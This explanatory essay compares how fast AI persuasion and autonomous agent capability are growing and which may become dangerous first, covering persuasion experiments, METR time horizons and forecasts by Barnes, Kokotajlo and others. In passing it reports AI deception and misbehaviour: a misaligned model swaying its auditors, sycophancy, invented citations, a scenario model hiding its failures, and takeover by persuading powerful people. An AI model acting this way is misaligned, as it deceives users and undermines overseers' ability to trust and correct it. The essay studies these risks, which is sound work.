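# AI persuasion and autonomous long-horizon capability: how fast each is growing and which becomes dangerous first

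## What is compared, and how each ability is measured

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments and developers worry about two of these models' abilities, persuasion and autonomous capability. Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Autonomous capability is the ability to complete multi-step tasks with tools and without human help. An AI system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal is called an agent. Researchers test the two abilities in separate experiments and report them in different units, and they disagree about which will reach a dangerous level first.

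Which ability becomes dangerous first matters because each would cause harm in a different way. A model that can persuade most people but fails at any job longer than a few minutes can do damage only through people, whether they use it to persuade others or take its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions scams, disinformation and coercive influence campaigns. It also mentions a case with no malicious user, in which a system with misaligned objectives (goals its makers did not intend) sways the people who audit it. A model that can work alone for days but convinces nobody would instead do harm through its use of tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) names the autonomous development of weapons of mass destruction and self-replication outside human control.

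The warning signs would also differ. An agent that breaks into a computer leaves traces that the computer's owner may notice. People who change their minds after a chat rarely report it, and the change may show up only in surveys, mixed in with everything else that affects opinion. The same precautions don't work for both abilities either. Cutting off internet access limits what an agent can do, but it does little to limit persuasion if users still read what the model writes.

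### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion in this sense includes honest argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by whether it bypasses the listener's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for instance by provoking fear or guilt or by inventing a deadline.

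The usual experiment measures only whether people changed their views, not whether the model manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also had an AI judge count eight manipulative cues in the model's replies. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their views, which is a good reason to keep the two measurements separate.

Participants in a persuasion experiment rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group, so that the groups start out alike on average. People in the treatment group each have a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for the statement, while people in the control group do something that should not change their view. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus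 that of the control group, in percentage points. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the statements concerned British policy, and each rating was the mean of three 0-to-100 scales. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

In a hypothetical study, 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half then talk to a model that argues for the charge, and the other half, the control group, talk to a model about gardening. Both groups start at an average of 45. The treatment group finishes at 56 and the control group at 48, so the persuasive effect is 56 − 48 = 8 percentage points. The control group rose 3 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it, so only 8 of the treatment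 group's 11 points can be attributed to the model's argument.

An effect of 8 points is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have shifted by 8 points, or one person in ten may have shifted by 80 while the others did not move. The effect is also measured minutes after the chat. To measure its durability, the share that remains after a stated time, researchers must contact people again.

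The choice of control group affects what a persuasion result means. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared their treatment group with people who had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group slanted information cards, so they measured what a conversation adds to slanted reading, which is a harder test. They also reported odds ratios (the odds of, say, a reversed opinion in one group divided by the odds in the other), which cannot be converted to percentage points without the underlying counts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a placebo group that watched an unrelated video. Its human persuaders appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds while its AI persuaders held conversations, so any gap between them combines the effect of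 the persuader with the effect of the format.

Some experimenters also measure actions. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition, and Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to charity. In the charity experiment, one percentage point of the bonus is a penny per person.

All of these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, training and tools researchers use to get a model's best performance in a test. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote prompts for eight persuasion strategies. They also trained some models specifically to persuade, using extra post-training (training that follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how it behaves). Poor elicitation makes a model look less persuasive than it is, and in tests of agents it likewise makes a model look less capable.

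### Measuring autonomous capability

The measure of autonomous long-horizon capability that most people quote is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues developed at METR, a research non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. The original 170 ranged from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to jobs of eight hours or more, such as making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR times professionals with about five years of relevant experience as they attempt the tasks, discards the failed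 attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A single slow worker distorts this mean less than an ordinary average. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes.

Some task lengths are estimates because METR could not get a usable completion time from anyone. Estimates are common among the long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

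METR runs each model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to organise its steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small practice set before the real test. The model then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six now), and each run counts as a success or a failure.

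The last step is to fit a curve. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues assume that it falls along a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape between 100% and 0%, when they plot it against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of t divides the odds of success by the same factor, e^β.

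If a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.8. That slope is roughly the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original tasks.

| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
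| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five, and a fifth of two hours is 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A steeper curve narrows the gap, so with β at 1.2 the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

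The reason success falls with task length is less settled. METR suggests that longer tasks may contain more steps that all have to go right, and credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same observation. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes ten steps in a row only 60% of the time. Ord's version implies an exponential curve instead of the logistic one, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, not a fifth.

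The 80% figure deserves less trust than the 50% figure. METR (2026) points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A move from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The 24 minutes in the invented example fall within that flat range.

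A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not, as is often assumed, to how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length rather than to each one. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The length must also be that of a single task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same rule a thousand short conversations with a thousand voters do not add up to a long task.

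Kwa and colleagues get the growth rate from a second, simpler fit. They plot the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. If horizons went from one hour to four in fourteen months, they would have doubled twice, giving a doubling time of seven months, close to the paper's figure for 2019 to 2025. METR trusts the slope more than the horizon of any one model, since a task set that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons together.

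### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who say that a model has "crossed a threshold" may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that it has matched a human baseline, the measured performance of the people researchers compare it with. Whether it has depends on who those people are. Hackenburg and colleagues used several baselines in 2026, from randomly recruited members of the public to champion debaters. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so an agent could beat the contractors' baseline but still fall short of the staff's.

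People who call an AI ability dangerous may mean that it has reached a capability threshold, a level at which a developer or government treats a model as needing extra precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each level at the minimal set of capabilities that such a path requires. It also sets lower alert thresholds to leave time to respond. The framework has included a level for harmful manipulation since September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its definition, which is based on misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The framework has no separate domain for autonomy. Google treats agency and tool use as ingredients of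 other risks, such as cyber attacks and automated AI research. Whether a model has reached a level is partly a matter of judgement, since Google may decide after an alert that the model is still far from the level and move the alert threshold.

Or they may mean that the model could cause a stated harm, such as shifting a national referendum by a given margin. A model can match a human baseline without being able to do this. For example, a model might outdo every human canvasser and move people by 8 points per conversation in a country of 30 million voters. If its operator can get 5,000 of them to complete the conversation, average opinion across the country moves by about a thousandth of a point. Moving it by one full point would take 3.75 million conversations, even if nobody drifted back. Hackenburg and colleagues caution about their own results that persuasive skill does not bring access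 to an audience, and that few people outside a paid survey will give a chatbot 14 minutes on public policy. A model could also cause the harm without matching the human baseline. One that was half as persuasive, and worse than a good canvasser, would move average opinion as much if it reached twice as many people.

With agents, the gap between baseline and harm depends on the consequences of failure. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and a 50% horizon doesn't show whether a model can reach that rate. An attacker who can retry freely needs a much lower success rate. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at some tasks, which is a reason to doubt that attempts would be independent.

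Persuasion experiments cannot directly test whether a model could cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in participants would be indefensible, so they measured small shifts in opinion about invented investment funds and food supplements, and about real policy questions. Anyone who claims that a model could swing an election has to extrapolate from shifts like these, using assumptions about reach and repetition that come from elsewhere.

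## The view that persuasion becomes dangerous first

The best-known statement of this view comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote on X on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman gave no reasons, and he was comparing persuasion with general intelligence, not with autonomous capability. General intelligence covers far more than finishing long tasks alone, so he could be right even if agents that work unaided for weeks arrive before superhuman persuaders do. He was still concerned about persuasion in 2025, when accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Cowen's interview *Sam Altman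 on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

Two earlier writers gave the reasons that Altman left out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a first attempt in *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, gave the fullest version in *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), and credited many of its ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. She compared persuasion with "long-horizon strategic planning". Her benchmark for such planning was an AI that could make general plans over months well enough to automate 90% of a chief executive's job. She estimated how likely three kinds of persuasive system were to become feasible at least a year before that, given about $100 million of dedicated effort.

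| System | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A person who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like. There is an even chance that they then trust it above other sources for the next few days. | 15% |
| Companion | After some months there is an even chance that the user has bonded with it. It then sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
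| Assistant | There is an even chance that the user trusts it over friends on questions they cannot check, and lets it filter their news. | 30% |

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". All of them are below 50%, and the chance of getting at least one of the three systems early could be anywhere from 30% to 75%, depending on how much the cases overlap. She also guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from AI systems with the wrong goals, carried about a tenth of the risk. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than the larger problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. So the people who argued most carefully for early persuasion considered it a real possibility but were far from predicting it.

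### Why persuasion might come early

Language models learn by imitating human text, which is full of sermons, advertisements, court speeches and quarrels. Barnes guessed that persuading most people is largely a matter of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of empathy or shared identity. A model can copy all of these without reasoning very carefully or consistently, so the words of skilled human persuaders give training a good starting point. This only works if most of what persuades is in the words. A chatbot can make the same promise as a neighbour of twenty years, but it lacks the history that helps make the neighbour's promise credible. Imitation alone would also leave a model at about the level of the people it copies.

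To get beyond that level, a model has to learn from results, which short conversations provide quickly and cheaply. Barnes calculated that $100 million buys five million hours of people's time at $20 an hour. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute chats, with the person reporting their opinion after each one. A developer training an agent on three-month projects would wait three months for each result. Errors also have less time to accumulate in a chat of a dozen replies than in a project of several hundred interdependent steps. Barnes argued that even if the reward were the person's opinion several days later, training would be much easier than teaching a system to act in the world over days to years.

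This argument depends on short conversations being enough for serious influence. Barnes argued that the effect of one chat can fade, as long as the system earns enough trust that the person comes back before it does. A series of short conversations can then add up to lasting influence. Her easily collected training signal is the weaker part of the case, because what people say just after a chat may differ from what they believe, and still more from what they later do. Kokotajlo accepted a version of this point in Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He and Collier agreed that a company training a chatbot to influence its users would find it hard to measure whether the influence was working, particularly at the speed that training requires.

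Mistakes also usually do less harm in conversation than in work with tools. An agent that deletes the wrong database may be unable to finish its task, whereas a chatbot whose argument fails can try another argument or another person. People also overlook many mistakes. Barnes points to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and to the companion app Replika, both of which gave some users the impression of a person behind the text. But these advantages depend on targets being interchangeable and unsuspecting. A model that an auditor catches in a lie may not get another chance. A clumsy attempt can also put off a whole audience at once. Kokotajlo told Collier that training Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to talk about "white genocide" (a conspiracy theory) backfires horribly. He said that someone who seriously wanted to win votes would give it only a very slight tilt.

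A persuasive chatbot would already have an audience. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year scenario, "hundreds of millions" of people talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and Kokotajlo told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. This partly answers the objection that few people will spend 14 minutes discussing public policy with a chatbot, because an assistant can influence people while helping them with something else.

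However, only the company that runs the assistant already has that audience, while an outside propagandist still has to find one. So the danger arises only if the company decides to persuade its users or its training produces persuasion that nobody intended. Kokotajlo doubts that companies are doing it deliberately, since no whistleblower has come forward. Unintended persuasion is more plausible. Barnes expected that developers who train on simple customer feedback would get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. Kokotajlo has heard from someone at OpenAI that its product teams in effect train ChatGPT to keep users and sell them upgrades, though this is one person's opinion, reported secondhand.

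The most ambitious argument is that a persuasive system needs no autonomous capability, because the people it persuades can act for it. *Persuasion Tools*, subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), describes political and religious movements using such tools to win converts and keep existing members. The members do the planning and organising, and the software only has to keep them convinced. The members must therefore be competent, stay loyal and work toward the same goals.

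In a bolder version of the argument, an AI wins over a handful of powerful people, such as the head of an AI company, instead of building a mass movement. Lenin and Hitler each took control of a state by getting other people to act for them, so one persuader can in principle go that far. But war and economic collapse helped both men, and most people with such ambitions fail. An AI could improve its odds by backing many promising allies at once, waiting for a crisis and dropping those who get nowhere. That plan would take years, so unless a human did the planning, the AI would need the long-horizon ability that persuasion was supposed to make unnecessary.

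### How high the ceiling might be

Most of these arguments concern a model that is only as persuasive as a good human persuader. A model far more persuasive than that could do more harm to a given audience, and Kokotajlo saw a lot of room for growth. He thought many strategies work only after being refined on a particular kind of person, which no human has the time or data to do. Software with records of millions of conversations might have both. He illustrated this with made-up figures for a program that can identify the challenge that flusters 90% of people in a given demographic group. If the program then expresses sympathy and changes the subject, half of them accept the conclusion a week later, compared with 10% otherwise. His point is reasonable, since even the best persuader in history had only one lifetime's experience, and there is no particular reason for the limit of persuasion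 to lie there.

Barnes herself raised the main objection, which comes from evolution. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have left few easy tricks that work on us. Evolution hardly selected for mathematical ability, so machines should overtake people in mathematics long before they do in persuasion. The historical record gives the objection some support. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes also looked at a review of research on propaganda and misinformation and found small measurable effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share.

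She replied that the doses had also been small, often a few minutes of television a week. In her view, a lack of personal attention is what currently limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably change people's views far more than any broadcast does, although she admitted that good data are hard to find. The evolutionary argument also applies best to brief contact with strangers we have no reason to trust, so it applies less well to a companion or assistant that someone has used every day for a year.

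This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. If it is right, the ceiling doesn't need to be high, because ordinary human influence could be dangerous enough when one operator supplies it to millions of people for hours a day. The reply also weakens the case for persuasion becoming dangerous early, since companions need months to form a bond and years to spread through a population. Barnes accepted that her scenario mattered only if AI progress was fairly slow. Better and more recent evidence on the ceiling comes from the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models out-persuaded champion debaters in text chat. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best humans are already at the limit.

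### How the forecasts have fared

*What 2026 looks like* appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its predictions are specific enough to check. In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2024, Russia and others use language models to flood American social media. Political campaigns train models on polling data, rewarding them for measured shifts towards "opinion X", and chatbots nudge their users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. They belong to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. American Christians have their own email client and payment processor.

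Very little of this has happened on the scale he described. Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that he "basically missed" on propaganda, since there had been some but less than he had feared. Much earlier, in a note written below the original scenario after ChatGPT's release, he had said he was "a bit less concerned" about AI persuasion but was not sure why. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which is otherwise full of praise for the scenario, also lists the propaganda prediction among the scenario's errors.

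The rest of the scenario did much better. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 totally correct. Seven were totally incorrect, including five for 2024, when the propaganda was supposed to take off. Not all of the errors for that year were about propaganda, since Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease and it didn't.

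His explanations for the miss are tentative. He used to think that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to adopt the technology than he feared, but he told Collier that this might not be true. He suggested that he may have extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies openly leaned left in their moderation. They later did less of it, and some changed sides. He also has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. It could be negligible, or it could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing.

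If that uncertainty is real, an effect that nobody can see is not evidence for the view either. The failed forecast mainly counts against the assumption that people will use persuasion techniques once AI makes them possible. Kokotajlo still believes that the techniques he described are technically possible, and he may be right, but the danger also depends on whether people want to use them and can reach an audience. In a comment on Barnes's essay, he had offered a milder scenario without chatbots, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of an hour of propaganda by 2026. He wanted researchers to track both quantities over time, which would have made this forecast much easier to judge than the story of the divided internet.

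Barnes also wrote scenarios, and a forecast in her central one for 2026 looks better today. She expected developers to improve assistants largely through user feedback, which would teach the assistants to argue strongly for the user's position on contentious topics and weakly for the other side. In his conversation with Collier, Kokotajlo's example of subtle influence is ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users. Collier mentions "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that some people develop during long chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that 2025 proved Altman right. That seems too generous, because sycophancy mostly strengthens what a person already thinks, and persuading millions of people of a view that someone else has chosen takes a different ability.

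In his scenario, Kokotajlo also predicted that AI agents able to use a computer, browse the internet and run for long periods would begin arriving in 2025. He expected developers to train them on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He told Collier that his prediction about the agents themselves was correct.

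## The view that autonomous capability becomes dangerous first

Kokotajlo was right about agents and wrong about propaganda, which fits the view that autonomous capability becomes dangerous first. Few writers argue for the whole view, and its parts come from two groups that disagree about most other things. Forecasters, now including Kokotajlo, expect agents to improve very fast, starting with coding and hacking. Sceptics about propaganda think people are hard to persuade, but they don't claim that agents are especially dangerous.

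### Why code is easier to train on than conversation

To improve a model's coding, a developer can give it a task with automatic tests, let it try a thousand times and train it on the attempts that pass, without anyone having to read the code. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call coding "an easy domain for procedural feedback" in *AI 2027*. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems overtake people by the end of 2027. In it, the training that teaches OpenBrain's models to code also makes them good hackers.

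The online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a training method that depends on automatic checking. The developer uses a lot of computing power on a problem, for instance by running many copies of a model and keeping the best answer, then trains a new model to reach that answer with less computing power. The process then repeats with the new model. This works only if there is a way to identify the best answer, as there is in mathematics and coding.

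Persuasion has no such check. A developer can restart a coding task from the same point as often as necessary, but someone who has heard one argument for a road charge is a different listener for the next. Each attempt needs a new person, and people vary far more than arguments do. Suppose that ratings shift by a standard deviation of 20 points from person to person whatever the argument, and that one pitch is truly 1 point better than another. The usual formula for the number of people who must hear each pitch is

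n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 1² ≈ 6,270

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Learning which of two pitches is slightly better takes about 12,500 conversations. At ten minutes each and Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, they cost about $42,000. Training has to average out the same noise, though it doesn't have to settle every such comparison.

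This argument is strong for short coding tasks but weaker for long-horizon work, because agents also need human data once their tasks get long. In the scenario, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, far more than the $100 million that Barnes budgeted for 30 million chats. It also struggles to train "research taste", the ability to choose what to study next, because feedback is slow and data are scarce. By March 2027 OpenBrain's models can also judge more subjective work, which extends the method beyond code. That might help with persuasion, although a speech's success depends on its listeners as well as its quality.

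### The signal that chatbots already have

A company with a popular chatbot can avoid paying human subjects, because its users have the conversations anyway. It can see whether they keep talking, come back the next day or buy a product the chatbot recommended. If a service with 100 million weekly users tried two sales pitches on 1% of them, it would have a million results within a week, far more than the 12,500 needed for the hypothetical comparison above.

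Training on human approval has already had side effects of this kind. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how raters rewarded claims with citations more than claims without them, so models learned to cite sources and to invent them when none existed. A false citation makes a claim more convincing, though nobody had set out to train persuasion.

This reply weakens the automatic-scoring argument more for sales and fraud than for politics. A purchase appears in the company's records within minutes, so the company could train a chatbot to sell almost as automatically as it trains one to code. A fraudster learns just as quickly whether a victim has paid. A change of mind about immigration leaves no such record, and time spent chatting is a poor measure of persuasion because people may return to a chatbot that already agrees with them.

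A developer could also have a second model play the listener, which costs very little. But training would then reward whatever persuades that model, and only tests on people could show whether it also persuades them.

### The order in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, strong coding and hacking come well before anyone reports exceptional persuasion.

| Date in the scenario | Ability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
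| Early 2026 | Hacking | OpenBrain's model matches a top professional team on tasks that take the team four hours. |
| February 2027 | Hacking | A newer model is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can run at once. |
| March 2027 | Coding | The next model is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. |
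| April 2027 | Deception | The same model flatters users and hides its failures more skilfully than earlier ones. |
| July 2027 | Companionship | One American in ten considers an AI "a close friend". |
| August 2027 | Propaganda | US officials worry that AI could run better propaganda campaigns than intelligence agencies. |
| October 2027 | Persuasion | A newspaper reports evaluations that show "off-the-charts" persuasion abilities. |

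In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives seven months before the newspaper report. That is a long gap, because by September OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But the public learns of the model's persuasive ability in October, and the model may have had it earlier. Milder influence, through flattery and friendship, also appears sooner. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its median forecast for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half, though the order could still hold.

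The AI 2027 team put much more work into hacking than into persuasion. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that its research supplements cover compute, timelines, the speed of AI takeoff, AI goals and security. None is devoted to persuasion. AI Futures Project's *Security Forecast* covers hacking and cyberwarfare, and some of its forecasts draw on anonymous polls of security professionals. Alexander reports that the team debated whether to include superhuman persuasion and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible". He adds that the story would change little without it, so the late date for persuasion did not come from a careful comparison.

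Alexander predicts that "AI will scare people with hacking before it scares people with bioterrorism or whatever." He gives three reasons. AI is improving especially quickly at coding, hackers don't need laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Only the first separates hacking from persuasion, since propagandists don't need a laboratory either and there are plenty of them.

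### Whether people are easy to persuade

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people are much less gullible than fears about propaganda assume. He argues that they judge what others tell them by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) applied this view to generative AI and concluded that worries about its effect on misinformation were "overblown".

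They argue that demand limits the spread of false stories more than supply does. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. Most of it reaches a small, very active group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. Producing more would therefore change little. Making it more attractive would also do little, because reliable content is so much more common. To shift the balance toward misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content. Personal targeting has mostly had small effects, and reaching people still costs money even when writing the message is free.

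The 2024 elections gave this view some support. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This evidence covers only one year's elections, and AI's effect on them depended on how people used it as well as on how persuasive it was.

Most of this evidence concerns published content, which people can scroll past, so it tells us less about conversations they choose to have. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots befriending people and then misleading them, calling it "entirely speculative". Barnes, by contrast, thought companions and assistants were twice as likely to arrive early as a highly competent persuader. The 2023 argument also relied on language models having no direct information about their users, which fits poorly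 with an assistant that someone has confided in for a year. Vigilance and the evolved resistance that Barnes considered probably protect people less from a source they already trust. Simon, Altay and Mercier also note that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies.

A related argument is that people adapt to attacks, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. A hacker can use the same flaw against every unfixed copy of a program, but a persuader who reuses a trick faces people who differ, grow suspicious and warn each other. Any single technique is therefore more useful to the hacker. Warnings protect people less when a persuader uses a different approach with each person, because they have no common trick to warn each other about.

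### Persuasion against self-interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people only where human limitations such as slowness matter a great deal, as in chess. In many other areas, they argue, some error is unavoidable and people are already close to the best possible performance. They give forecasting geopolitical events and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" as examples, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software tools.

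Altman's post, the *AI 2027* scenario and the claim that people are not gullible all concern persuasion in general, without the restriction to self-interest. So does Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of models with champion debaters, because someone who changes their rating of a British policy gives up nothing. Their result is strong evidence against any claim that people are the better persuaders overall, but it is little evidence on whether a model could talk someone into handing over their savings.

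Putting small sums of money at stake does not close the gap between persuasion experiments and dangerous requests. In an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often donate willingly, so a donation is weak evidence that they would comply with a dangerous request. The objection applies at least as well to the £1 bonuses in the 2026 experiments. *Believe Me* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying those experiments show AI is better at "text-based persuasion with real world consequences", but the real consequences amounted to pennies.

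*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites a 2025 debate experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, out-persuaded human debaters more often than not. That experiment tested persuasion in general, not whether people could be persuaded to act against their own interests. The paper's other examples are more relevant. They include suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a Replika companion. These people did act against their own interests, but it is hard to know what they would have done without the chatbot, and nobody compared the chatbots with a trained human persuader, as the prediction requires.

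The critic's point about forecasting is stronger. The essay cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which finds that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Models would have to clearly beat those forecasters, not just match them, to refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Such a result would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about persuasion, since they give the same reason for both.

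Alexander gives another reason to doubt that people are near the limit of persuasive ability. He argues that charisma, like running speed, follows a bell curve with a few extraordinary people at the far end. If there were a limit just above the best humans, many talented people would cluster near it, and they don't. This suggests that better persuaders than Bill Clinton are possible. How much more they would achieve is unclear, because listeners with a good reason to refuse can still do so, however persuasive the speaker is.

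Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs more precision, and they are unsure how much allowance to make for limited human patience. That allowance could decide whether the prediction holds. A chatbot that argues no better than a salesman but can talk to a lonely person every evening for a year may get money from them that the salesman never could. The person would lose the money whether or not this counts as outperforming the salesman, which is partly a question of definition.

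Even if the prediction is right, persuasion could become dangerous first, because a criminal could run a hundred thousand copies of an AI no more persuasive than an ordinary con artist. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be easier to control if the worry about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. That is a reason to worry less about both abilities, and they don't conclude that agents are the greater danger.

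### Growth rates and incidents

AI models' time horizons have doubled every few months. The AI Futures Project calculated in 2025 that, if the trend kept speeding up, models could be 80% reliable by March 2027 at software tasks that take a skilled person years. There is no comparable forecast for persuasion, where researchers measure gains in percentage points.

Part of this contrast comes from the units. Task length has no upper limit, but a rating scale stops at 100, so someone who starts at 45 can rise by at most 55 points. Progress in agents also looks modest when measured in points. If the hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon improved to four hours, its success rate on four-hour tasks would rise from 35% to 50%. Even so, the ability to complete longer tasks lets an agent do new kinds of work, such as carrying out an entire break-in, while an extra point of persuasion increases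 an existing effect.

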